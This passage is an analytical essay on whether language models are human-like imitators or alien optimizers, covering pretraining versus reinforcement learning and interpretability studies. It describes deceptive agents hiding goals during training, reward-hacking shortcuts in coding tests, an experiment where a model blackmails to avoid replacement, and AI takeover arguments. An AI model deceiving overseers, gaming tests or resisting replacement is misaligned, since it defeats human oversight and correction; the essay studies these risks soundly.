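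Yudkowsky doesn't expect GPT to factor large numbers, but his examples show that the training task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. Even a reader who called his reasoning invalid didn't dispute this. It's more doubtful that a harder task leads to an inhuman way of thinking. People face impossible prediction tasks too, so we can't infer how a learner thinks from how hard its task would be to do perfectly. The same reader compared predicting text with predicting the activity of the light-sensitive cells in one's own eyes, which nobody could do perfectly but people only need to do well enough to get around. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the related point that, at the level where a language model predicts tokens, a person predicts their next sensory input.

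### The actress in the bar

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare an LLM to an actress who learns to predict each of the drunks in a particular bar. Learning this doesn't make her drunk. If it did, she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol, and her predictions would get worse. Somebody who kept adjusting her brain to improve the predictions would learn to keep her sober.

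People sometimes predict another person's anger by letting themselves feel a little of it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this works because the other person has a similar brain. A network doesn't start out similar to the person whose writing it predicts, so it can't use itself as a model of that person. A good predictor must also account for several states of mind the writer might be in, while the writer is in only one. They conclude that a model trained only on kind words would give a moving performance, but that whatever produced it would not be very human-like.

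Drunkenness is a convenient example because being drunk would make the actress worse at acting. But a network that has to predict mathematical proofs benefits from being able to do mathematics, so it may well acquire that ability from the proofs' writers. It is less clear whether a network would acquire kindness. To predict what a kind nurse will say, it has to work out what would comfort the patient, but it needn't care whether the patient is comforted. A hunter can likewise understand a deer without caring about its welfare. This is a good reason not to assume that the network shares the nurse's concern, though it doesn't follow that the network cares about something else.

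Comparing the network to an actress also makes it easy to imagine a hidden agenda, because an actress has a life outside the theatre and may be playing a nurse only because she needs the money. A character in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about AI safety, doesn't find the comparison compelling. One reason to agree with her is that training adjusted the network to produce this behaviour directly, so we needn't suppose that a performer was already there with motives of their own.

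In a note to *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes calls Yudkowsky's post even more pessimistic than his own view, and he doesn't accept it. He gives his reasons in *Foom & Doom 2*, where he thinks today's language models nearly always produce a particular skilful output because a person would have written it in similar circumstances. That could be true even if the network arrived at the output in a very strange way. If a model comforts a patient because a nurse would, its next message will probably also be something a nurse would write. An actress becomes dangerous when she has a reason to leave her role, and a model that gets its skill from human examples doesn't obviously have such a reason.

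Byrnes admits that a network may group circumstances as "similar" in ways a human would not. He mentions Microsoft's Bing chatbot (Sydney), which made death threats. He sees the network's inhuman workings as a reason to expect odd behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but not as enough reason to suspect a plot. He expects this reassurance to weaken if developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

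### What might be inside a predictor

The actress is only one guess about what prediction training produces. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) list several others and work out what each would do. Their work is theoretical and is about models more capable than those of the time. They reject some candidates because they doubt such systems could predict well enough. For example, a model that represented only the writer would do badly, because what people write depends on what is going on around them.

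The remaining candidates include:

- a plain predictor, which works out what is likely to come next and outputs it;
- an agent that values prediction, which chooses its outputs so that its predictions will be accurate;
- a deceptive agent, which predicts well during training only to protect some other goal.

Hubinger and colleagues compare the candidates by their "camera", the process that turns facts about the world into data. For a language model, the camera consists of people writing about events and developers collecting and filtering the text. A plain predictor estimates what this camera will show next. A deceptive agent whose goal was to maximise paperclips would in effect have a camera that counted paperclips, and it would choose whatever output led to the highest count.

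A plain predictor and an agent that values prediction may give identical answers until an answer affects what comes later. Suppose the likeliest next word in a story has a probability of 0.6, but the ten words after it will be hard to predict, with a probability of 0.2 each. The model could instead start a repetitive list. That has a probability of only 0.1 of being the right continuation, but each of the next ten words would then have a probability of 0.9. The expected number of correct predictions is

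- 0.6 + 10 × 0.2 = 2.6 for the likeliest word;
- 0.1 + 10 × 0.9 = 9.1 for the list.

A plain predictor makes each prediction separately, so it chooses the likeliest next word. An agent that optimizes for long-run accuracy would instead start a list, because the words that follow would be easier to predict. With more power, it might try to make the world more predictable too.

A model that only predicts text can also be dangerous, because it may predict what a dangerous writer would say. As AIs produce more of the world's text, a model asked for brilliant research might infer that the most likely author is an AI, possibly a hostile one. Hubinger and colleagues compare such a model to a person doing their best to imitate a hostile superintelligence, and argue that we shouldn't trust that person either. They suggest wording requests so that the model predicts careful humans instead.

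### Which of them would training favour?

Hubinger and colleagues think training a model to predict is less likely to create a deceptive agent than training it to pursue a complicated goal. Any model that training might produce needs to know a great deal about the world, so the candidates differ mainly in how much extra information it takes to specify their goals. Specifying accurate prediction would take much less information than specifying what people want.

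Invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose each additional bit needed to specify a goal halves the chance that training will find it. Suppose also that specifying prediction takes 20 bits, making paperclips 20, and satisfying human preferences 50. Training for human preferences could produce an agent with the intended goal, or one that wants paperclips and satisfies people as a means to that end. The paperclip goal takes 30 fewer bits to specify, so it is 2^30, or about a billion, times more likely. Training for prediction doesn't have this disadvantage, because the intended goal takes no more bits than the paperclip goal.

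The comparison is more complicated in practice, because a plain predictor also has to represent how its data is collected (its "camera"), including what the data would look like in strange cases, such as when nobody is collecting any. A deceptive agent could work this out whenever it needed to, but it would have to represent some way of measuring its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues can't say which of the two would have the shorter description. They suggest making the method of data collection as simple as possible, to shorten the plain predictor's description.

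Pretraining also scores each prediction separately, so it doesn't directly reward long-term plans. But a network that predicts people must be able to work out their plans, and later reinforcement learning could use that ability differently. A model trained to be helpful might begin by predicting a helpful person. Training might then discard most of that person and keep only the part that plans. Cohen and Hutter argue that such a part has no reason to act on its plans, but their argument applies only to pure imitation, so it doesn't rule this out. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that a model remains a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback.

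In one proposed test, researchers ask the model which experiment they will run next and what the result will be, and say they will try to make its answer come true. An agent that values accuracy has a reason to name a simple experiment, because its prediction is then more likely to succeed. The researchers then repeat the question but promise to ignore the answer. If the model names simpler experiments only in the first case, that suggests it is trying to make its predictions accurate. Other proposed tests check whether the model wants money, or what it would do if people tried to shut it down.

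The answers are hard to interpret. A plain predictor may say it wants money because it is predicting a person who does. The researchers could compare the model's answers with people's, and compare the model before and after reinforcement learning. But a deceptive agent could give whatever answers its makers hoped for. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think such tests can reveal warning signs but can't show that a model isn't deceptive. Researchers would need to look inside the model to show that.

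### How much depends on its being alien

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but speaks for himself on this subject, has examined Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that strange machinery would lead to disaster. In his summary, they argue that current methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives, and that the world such an AI would like best contains almost nothing of value to people. They conclude that building a superintelligent AI by anything like current methods would end in disaster, because it could take over and create that world.

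Carlsmith has doubts about the first step. Pretraining gives a network human concepts such as goodness, and later training can build on them. Evolution couldn't build a motive on the concept of reproductive success, because our ancestors had no such concept. He also thinks that anyone who treated Sydney's outbursts as evidence of an alien mind should count the better-behaved chatbots that followed as evidence against one. Still, he finds strange motives plausible. In one case, an OpenAI model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task kept breaking off into meaningless phrases about illusions and marinade.

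Carlsmith's main objection is that an AI with strange motives wouldn't necessarily cause disaster. A program that labels photographs may call a gorilla a school bus after somebody adds a faint pattern to the picture. No person would make that mistake, yet the program still labels most new photographs correctly. An alien AI will behave oddly in some situations, but it would cause a catastrophe only if it behaved oddly in the situations that matter, and in a way that involved seizing power. He thinks the book doesn't establish either condition.

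He also thinks the argument is wrong to require that an AI be safe with unlimited power, since most of us wouldn't trust a human with that either. Developers could aim instead for an AI that follows instructions safely and accepts correction. It might refuse to take part in something immoral but still let developers retrain it. An AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty could still meet that standard.

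A questioner at one of Carlsmith's talks objected that a program for labelling photographs doesn't search for anything, whereas an AI that searches hard for the best plan may find the cases where its idea of honesty differs from ours. Carlsmith agreed that this was a good reason to worry. He hopes an AI could simply reject dishonest actions, as an honest person may refuse to tell one lie even to avoid telling five later. But he concedes that an AI working towards long-term results might look for ways to get around its own refusals.

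This exchange suggests that how an AI searches matters more to the risk than whether its motives are alien. Byrnes's argument about ruthlessness doesn't depend on alien motives, since the AI in his example drugs people to make them happy. Carlsmith also warns that human-like motives could cause trouble. Developers test and alter AIs in ways that would be wrong to impose on a person, and an AI with a human-like character might react as a person would.

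In December 2025 Carlsmith said that researchers had not yet seen a model reason that it was an alien with different values and should therefore take over. He thought models were nearly capable of such scheming, so he counted its absence as some evidence against the alien view. He added that this could change within months.

### Planning a rhyme

Researchers can now test some claims about a network's inner workings by changing its internal activity and seeing how this affects what it writes. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more readable approximation of the model from about 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable ideas.

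The researchers gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added "green", it wrote a line that led naturally to "green", although this spoiled the rhyme.

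So a system that outputs one token at a time can choose a word several tokens ahead and write towards it. Its plan caused the words, because changing the plan changed the whole line. But the plan covered only one line of verse, and a person writing a couplet might plan the same way, and so might Yudkowsky's actress playing a poet. Lindsey and colleagues also reported that their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

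### A workspace for words

According to global workspace theory, an account of consciousness from neuroscience, the brain does most of its work automatically and makes only a small part of it widely available. A person can talk about that part, keep it in mind and reason with it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude has something that serves these same functions.

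They looked for it with a tool called the Jacobian lens, which measures how internal activity affects later outputs, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). In mathematics, a Jacobian is a table showing how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Suppose that strengthening one pattern raises the model's score for the word "France" by 0.3 in one context and 0.5 in another, but lowers it by 0.2 in a third. The average effect is 0.2. Averaging helps to separate a pattern that generally prepares the model to say "France" from one that does so only in a single sentence.

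Gurnee and colleagues call the patterns they found the J-space. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) locates it in a band of layers in the middle of the network. According to Anthropic, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. The same internal state can therefore serve several tasks, as an idea does when a person has it in mind.

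The researchers also blocked the J-space. Claude still talked normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions. It doesn't need the J-space for grammar or simple facts, and the patterns in the J-space are weaker than many others in the network. This experiment makes the claim much stronger, because removing a pattern that merely accompanied the model's reasoning wouldn't harm that reasoning.

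The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic studying its own model. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* collects responses it invited from outside experts. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache, are well placed to judge the comparison because they helped develop the workspace theory that inspired the study. They also exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey, and the report changed partly in response. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and says the findings don't show whether Claude has experiences.

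The lens is also designed to find only patterns that prepare the model to say something, so it could miss an aim that the network pursued but never came close to putting into words. Having a workspace doesn't show that the network learned as a brain does, either. Any system that must apply many kinds of knowledge to one sentence might benefit from somewhere to share it.

### Changing a trait or an emotion

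Other studies have looked for character traits. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues studied two open models with 7 and 8 billion adjustable numbers. They told each model to show a trait, such as malice or flattery, while it answered a set of questions. They then had it answer the same questions while avoiding the trait. Subtracting the average internal activity in the second case from that in the first gave a vector for the trait:

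*v* = average activity with the trait − average activity without it

They could then add a multiple of *v* to the model's activity as it wrote. Adding the malice vector made its answers more malicious, and the vectors for flattery and making up facts likewise increased those behaviours. Further training on flawed data also changed these traits. The shift in internal activity along each vector correlated strongly with the change in behaviour, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

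This supports the idea that these models contain something like character traits, which affect what they write. But the researchers chose the traits in advance, so the method couldn't reveal traits nobody had thought of. They also relied on another language model to score most of the answers. Changing the activity too strongly made the models less capable.

Anthropic researchers reported similar work on emotions in 2026. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and extracted a pattern of the model's internal activity for each one. In one test, the model learned that it was about to be replaced and could blackmail the person responsible. Strengthening the desperation pattern made blackmail more likely, and strengthening the calm pattern made it less likely. The patterns can therefore influence important decisions, whether or not the model feels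 anything.

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept all this, because an actress who plays a desperate woman must also represent desperation. The emotion patterns mostly followed what mattered in the current passage rather than a lasting mood. This fits their comparison quite well, but it also fits the persona selection model, since a character's feelings change from scene to scene too.

Showing that a model has a lasting goal would take different evidence. To show that it had a hidden goal of gaining more computing power, for example, researchers would have to find an internal state that led it towards that result in unrelated tasks, such as writing code, giving business advice and planning a holiday. They would also have to show that the model stopped pursuing that result when they removed the state. Finding a trait such as malice wouldn't be enough, because a malicious person needn't be working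 towards anything in particular. The studies of verse, the workspace, traits and emotions didn't find such a goal, but they weren't designed to search for every goal a model might have, so they can't rule one out.

### Comparing a network with a brain

If a language model's internal activity resembled a person's brain activity, that would be evidence against the idea that the model works in a wholly different way from a human brain. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues compared brain activity with the activity of Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition network. The half of Whisper that produces text works much like a language model.

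Researchers recorded about 100 hours of everyday conversations in hospital with four people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. They ran the same speech through Whisper and, for each electrode, fitted a formula that predicted brain activity from a weighted sum of Whisper's internal activity. They then tested the formulas on conversations they hadn't used to fit them.

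The predictions worked. Whisper's activity representing the sounds of speech was better at predicting activity in brain areas involved in hearing and speaking, while its activity representing words was better for areas that process language at a higher level. The test used new conversations, so the formula can't have succeeded merely by memorising the old ones.

The match could also arise because both systems were processing the same words, and both need to tell a noun from a verb or a question from an answer. Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth have argued that language models may match brain recordings because they discover features that are useful for many language tasks, not because the brain also works by predicting the next word. Researchers can use a fitted formula to show that two systems contain related information, even if the systems use it differently.

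The recordings also compare adult brains with a finished network, so they can't show that the two learned in the same way. OpenAI trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed speech, or about 78 years of continuous audio. Children learn to talk from far less speech, and without transcripts.

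## Whether current abilities come from imitation or reinforcement

A finished network doesn't show which stage of training produced an ability. If a chatbot proves a theorem, it may have learned how from the proofs in its pretraining text or from the rewards it later got for correct answers. Byrnes expects today's models to behave mostly like people because he thinks they get their skill mostly from copying people. His expectation therefore depends on how much of their skill comes from imitation, and on whether that share is shrinking.

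### Counting in bits

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes asks why an AI would produce an output that forms part of a skilful plan. For a current language model, he says the explanation is 99 percent that a person would have written the same thing in similar circumstances, and 1 percent post-training. For a brain-like AGI, he says it would be 99 percent that the output is part of a plan the AI wants to carry out.

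He supports the figure with an example he calls "somewhat-made-up", in which someone asks a model for a difficult proof. The table gives his guesses for the probability of a correct answer at each stage of training, and converts each improvement into bits, where one bit is a doubling of the probability.

| Stage | Probability of a correct proof | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10^-50 | |
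| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| After training on human or AI feedback | 1% | 3.3 |
| After RLVR | 30% | 4.9 |

Pretraining supplies about 156 bits and post-training about 8, so pretraining still accounts for 95 percent of the total. Post-training's 5 percent is five times Byrnes's figure of 1 percent.

Pretraining's share depends heavily on the assumed starting probability. It would be 87 percent if the model had started at 10^-20, and 99 percent if it had started at about 10^-250. A longer text also lowers the starting probability. A network that picks at random from 100,000 tokens has a probability of 10^-500 of writing one particular text of 100 tokens, however simple the mathematics in it. Many of the bits therefore come from learning to write recognisable language, which is essential but isn't what most people mean by mathematical skill.

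Counting successes instead of bits gives the opposite impression. In 1,000 attempts, the pretrained model in Byrnes's example produces one correct proof and the finished model produces 300. Anyone using the model would think that post-training had made nearly all the difference. But without pretraining, reinforcement learning would need about 10^50 attempts to find the first correct proof to reward, whereas a pretrained model needs about 1,000. (AlphaZero could manage without human examples because even two terrible chess players sometimes produce a winner, so it had successes to learn from early on.)

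Byrnes thinks that RLVR, like training on feedback, changes the network much less than pretraining does. RLVR uses more computing power than training on feedback, but he thinks most of it goes to generating attempts and relatively little to adjusting the network. He adds that this might change if developers scale up RLVR enough.

Even if he is right about the bits, a few of them can change what a model usually does. The 8 bits in his example amount to a 300-fold increase, which would be enough to turn something a model does once in 300 replies into something it does almost every time.

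### Imitation weighted by reward

When developers want reinforcement learning to stay close to the base model, they subtract a penalty for moving away from it. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the base model's probabilities and π is the new model's. The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new model's own answers. It is zero if the two models are identical, and it grows as the new model gives answers that the base model would rarely give. β sets how much the penalty counts.

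The best possible result has a simple form:

π(answer) ∝ π₀(answer) × exp(reward/β)

Each answer's new probability is its base probability multiplied by a factor based on its reward, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Tomasz Korbak and two colleagues argued in 2022 that this kind of training is better viewed as Bayesian inference, with the base model's probabilities as prior beliefs and the reward as evidence.

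Suppose a model has to write a program that passes some tests, and it can take a shortcut by recognising the tests and printing the expected answers. The base model does this 0.1 percent of the time, because some people do, and the shortcut earns 1 point more than an honest attempt. If β = 1, the shortcut's weight grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and its probability rises only to about 0.3 percent. If β = 0.1, the factor is e^10 (about 22,000), and the probability rises to about 96 percent.

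So a behaviour can originate in imitation and become common through reward. The model in this example learned the shortcut from people but behaves quite unlike most of them. Knowing where an ability or habit came from isn't enough to predict how often a model will use it.

The formula also explains why imitation can persist. Two answers that get the same reward keep the ratio they had in the base model, however small β is. The model in the earlier example wrote nine sincerely kind replies for every one that was part of a trick, and that ratio stays the same if both kinds get the same reward. But if the tricks get half a point more and β = 0.1, training multiplies their weight relative to the sincere replies by about 148, which results in about 16 tricks for every sincere reply.

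A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested that reinforcement learning might turn a language model into a planner that kept human-like goals because it started as an imitator. Under this formula, that could happen if human-like ways of doing a task earned as much reward as the alternatives. It becomes less likely where ruthless methods earn more reward and the penalty is weak.

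Many developers now leave the penalty out when they train models to reason. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe, drops it because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway. A survey, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists several other open recipes that omit it, but also describes two that kept it and still reported large gains. In one comparison, the penalty kept the model so close to its starting point that its scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, levelled off. Without the penalty, how far a model moves depends mainly on which responses it generates during training and how long developers train it.

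### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Cohen and colleagues doubt that the penalty makes a model safe, even when developers keep it. The penalty measures the distance from a base model, which itself only approximates people. Suppose a careful employee would never delete the company's records, but an imitator of that employee gives deletion a probability of 0.5 percent. A system that deletes the records 0.5 percent of the time matches the imitator and incurs no penalty. A system that always deleted them would incur a penalty of only log 200, or about 5.3.

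They expect the problem to be worst in unfamiliar situations. A good predictor can't rule out many behaviours in a situation it has never seen anyone face, and it should be especially slow to rule out simple ones. Reinforcement learning can then find whichever of these behaviours gets the most reward. Cohen and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealised predictor. They showed that after something unprecedented happens, behaviour can get close to the maximum reward while incurring a penalty that depends on how simple the event and the goal are to describe. More human data helps, but extremely slowly.

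They also ran an experiment in which Mixtral, an open language model, wrote a student's lines in a conversation, and a second system, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote the teacher's. The teacher system received more reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as more positive. The researchers limited its total KL divergence from Mixtral over the conversation instead of applying a fixed penalty.

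With a limit of 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also said nothing, and the rating program counted an empty reply as neutral and gave it half the maximum score. With a limit of 10, the teacher fell silent less consistently. A system with that limit can do something every time only if the base model would do it in at least one in e^10 (about 22,000) conversations. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real lessons has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 chose the original Mixtral teacher over the one with the limit of 20 about 89 percent of the time.

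The experiment shows that a model can stay fairly close to its base model, by the usual measure, while behaving in a way that almost nobody would. The teacher's silence was rude rather than dangerous, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that current systems are too weak to test their theorem directly. They suggest instead measuring a model's distance from an imitator that asks for help when unsure, but nobody yet knows how to build a practical version of such an imitator for language models.

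### What a base model can already do

Byrnes's figures for the proof are guesses, but researchers have tested how much base models can do before any reinforcement learning. In February 2026 he cited three studies from 2025 to support his claim that language models get their abilities almost entirely from pretraining.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, let base models and their RLVR-trained versions try each problem many times. They used a measure called pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, then

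pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A model that succeeds on one attempt in a thousand has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts.

A made-up case shows why the number of attempts matters. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5 percent of its attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 90 percent of the time and never solves the other. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 5 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only one.

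Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, using models with up to 32 billion adjustable numbers. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one training run, the score on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while the score for 256 attempts fell.

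A base model might reach a correct final answer by luck, so the researchers read its reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 such problems from a set of school mathematics questions, the reasoning was sound throughout in at least one attempt. Results were similar in programming, where a lucky guess would rarely pass all the tests. On one competition, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could.

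The KL penalty can't explain these results, because Yue and colleagues left it out of their own main training runs. When they added a small penalty, the single-attempt score hardly changed, but the score for 128 attempts fell a lot. In a note to *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes said he wasn't sure how much to trust the study's numbers.

If the skill is already in the base model, it might be possible to bring it out without further training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) changed only how they drew answers from the model. They raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaled, which strongly favours the answers that were already most probable.

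Sharpening the probabilities of complete answers differs from the usual method of sharpening the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model might begin a solution in two ways. The first leads to a single answer with a probability of 0.4, and the second to two answers with probabilities of 0.3 each. If sharpening means raising probabilities to the fourth power, applying it only to the first choice gives the two beginnings weights of 0.4^4 and 0.6^4, which strongly favours the second. When complete answers are sharpened, the weights are 0.4^4 and 0.3^4 + 0.3^4, which favours the first beginning, the one that leads to the most probable answer.

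There are far too many possible answers to calculate this directly, so Karan and Du's program writes a draft, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything from there. It then compares the probabilities the base model gives the two versions, and uses the result to decide whether to keep the new one. The program never checks whether an answer is correct.

A 7-billion-parameter base model specialised in mathematics scored 49.6 percent on 500 competition problems with ordinary sampling. Sharpening the probability distribution for each token raised this to 69.0 percent, and Karan and Du's method raised it to 74.8 percent. Reinforcement learning on similar problems gave 78.5 percent, so their method recovered 87 percent of that gain without further training. On a programming test, the base model scored 57.3 percent with their method and the reinforcement-trained model scored 53.7 percent,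 though its reinforcement learning had covered only mathematics.

The method has to generate about nine times as many tokens, and Karan and Du tried it only on small models. But the base versions of those models could show the mathematical skill without further training, so it is hard to argue that most of it came from reinforcement learning.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in trained models' reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step per model, such as checking a result or going back to try something else. For each kind, they found a pattern that, when added to the base model's internal activity, made it take that kind of step.

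They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the solution. Where the trained model would have chosen a different token, the researchers used its internal activity to decide which kind of step to add. For one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, the base model solved 69.5 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, the trained model 97.2 percent and the hybrid 95.5 percent. Across four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed about 76 percent of the gap on average, although the researchers intervened on only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. Random patterns of the same strength made the models worse.

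Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. Their conclusion is persuasive for these models, but the contribution still matters, since knowing when to check a step is a large part of being good at mathematics. The hybrid also relied on the trained model for its timing, and the researchers had fitted the added patterns to the trained model's choices.

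By contrast, the hybrids closed only about 11 percent of the gap when the models had learned by distillation, which means imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model. Yue and colleagues similarly found that a distilled model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts both had. Imitation therefore seems better than reinforcement learning at adding abilities to a small model, which supports Byrnes's account in one way. But the stronger model in both studies was DeepSeek-R1, which had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. A model can thus learn by imitation a skill that another model developed through reward, and it is then imitating a machine rather than a person.

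QwQ-32B, one of the models Venhoff and colleagues studied, was trained first to imitate examples of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning. Its hybrid closed only about 20 percent of the gap, so the 76 percent figure may be a poor guide to models trained with both methods.

### New solutions after longer training

Contrary to Yue and colleagues, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL*, a study from the chip maker NVIDIA, that reinforcement learning can find strategies the starting model can't reach even with extensive sampling, if training goes on long enough. On some tasks, the starting model never produced a correct solution, while the trained model succeeded every time.

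The model was small, with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. NVIDIA's technical report on it, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes training on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The training took about 16,000 hours of chip time, or three weeks on 32 chips. Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 13.9 in programming. The largest gain, 54.8 points, was in logic puzzles, for which ordinary text probably offers less practice.

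NVIDIA kept a KL penalty but made it very small, with β = 0.0001. When progress stalled or scores dropped, the researchers replaced the original model in the penalty with a recent version of the one they were training. Repeated resets can let a model move far from the original, even if the penalty keeps each version close to the last. Under the formula for reward-weighted imitation, one round of ideal training in the earlier example with β = 1 multiplies the shortcut's odds by e and leaves it near 0.3 percent. If each round starts from the result of the previous one and uses it as the new base model, the shortcut reaches 96 percent after ten rounds, the same as after one round with β = 0.1.

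Longer training can also build a solution in stages. A model may almost never complete a ten-step puzzle at first. Once reward has made it reliable at the early steps, it gets many more chances to try the later ones. The complete solution can then be new even if the starting model occasionally took each step.

It is hard to prove that a solution was absent beforehand. If a model fails 256 times out of 256, its real success rate could still be as high as about 1 percent. ProRL also started from another distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, not a raw base model, so its starting model had already learned to reason by imitating a model trained with reinforcement learning. The study is good evidence that more reinforcement learning can extend what a small model does, but it doesn't show how far one could get starting from human text alone.

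Longer training had limits too. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, the gains shrank after thousands of steps, and performance then levelled off or began to fall. The company's next method, BroRL, has the model make more attempts at each problem. In June 2026, researchers were still arguing about whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base. That month, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* claimed that it can with a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems.

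These results conflict less than they seem to. Yue and colleagues tested what typical training had done to particular models, and left open whether much more of it would change the outcome. ProRL trained for longer and on more varied tasks. Together, the results suggest that a modest amount of reinforcement learning mostly makes existing skills reliable, while a large amount can sometimes add new ones.

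### Reinforcement learning at the frontier

The leading models are far larger than any of these, and their developers have far more computing power. In October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to estimate from published charts how much reinforcement learning those developers used and what using more would require. His figures describe the models of that time.

Ord estimated that reinforcement learning added only about 1 percent to the total computing used to train the first reasoning models. Much of their improvement came from writing longer chains of reasoning, about 30 times as long in one comparison, which reinforcement learning had taught them to use productively. By July 2025 developers were using much more computing for reinforcement learning. A chart xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 suggested that the company had used about as much for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.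 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hadn't quite reached that level but were probably close.

xAI trained Grok 4 on a far larger scale than the open experiments, in a data centre with 200,000 chips. If those chips were about as fast as the ones used for ProRL, the data centre could have matched ProRL's 16,000 chip-hours in about five minutes.

Ord also found that reinforcement learning needs huge increases in computing to keep producing gains. In OpenAI's chart for its first reasoning model, o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33 to 66 percent. Letting the model think for 100 times as long raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. Ord calculated that matching that larger gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Data from o1 and its successor, o3, were roughly consistent with this estimate.

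One reason is that RLVR gives a model little to learn from. If the model writes 8,000 tokens and a program marks the answer right or wrong, the mark carries at most one bit of information. In pretraining, the model would learn from 8,000 separate predictions in the same amount of text. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing as pretraining does.

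Reinforcement learning at first used such a small share of total computing that developers could increase it greatly without raising the total much. Once it uses as much computing as pretraining, say one unit each, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times. Ord estimated that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning, which he considered infeasible. He expected at most one more tenfold increase that would add little to total computing.

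These estimates are rough, partly because Ord had to read some of them from charts with unnumbered horizontal axes. Better training methods could also change the relationship. Leading models have kept improving since he wrote, but public evidence doesn't show how much of that came from reinforcement learning. His argument gives a reason to expect pretraining to remain important, but a developer can use half its computing for reinforcement learning and get less than half of the model's abilities from it, or more than half of its habits.

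In February 2026, a reader told Byrnes that studies of earlier models may soon stop being relevant because reinforcement learning makes up a growing part of training. The objection is strong, because all three studies Byrnes cited used models with at most 32 billion adjustable numbers and far less reinforcement learning than Grok 4 appears to have had.

Nobody outside the companies can check whether the results hold for the leading closed models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic haven't published full accounts of how they split computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning, or of how close they keep their models to the base model during training. They also don't release the base models behind their best systems, which Yue and colleagues' test requires. The companies could run the test themselves by taking problems that a finished model solves reliably, having its base model try each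 one thousands of times, and publishing how many it never solved. They would also need to say how much of the pretraining text came from earlier AIs, because a base model that learned from a reinforcement-trained model's solutions could pass the test without having learned those skills from people.

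## Whether open-ended discovery needs a goal-directed learner

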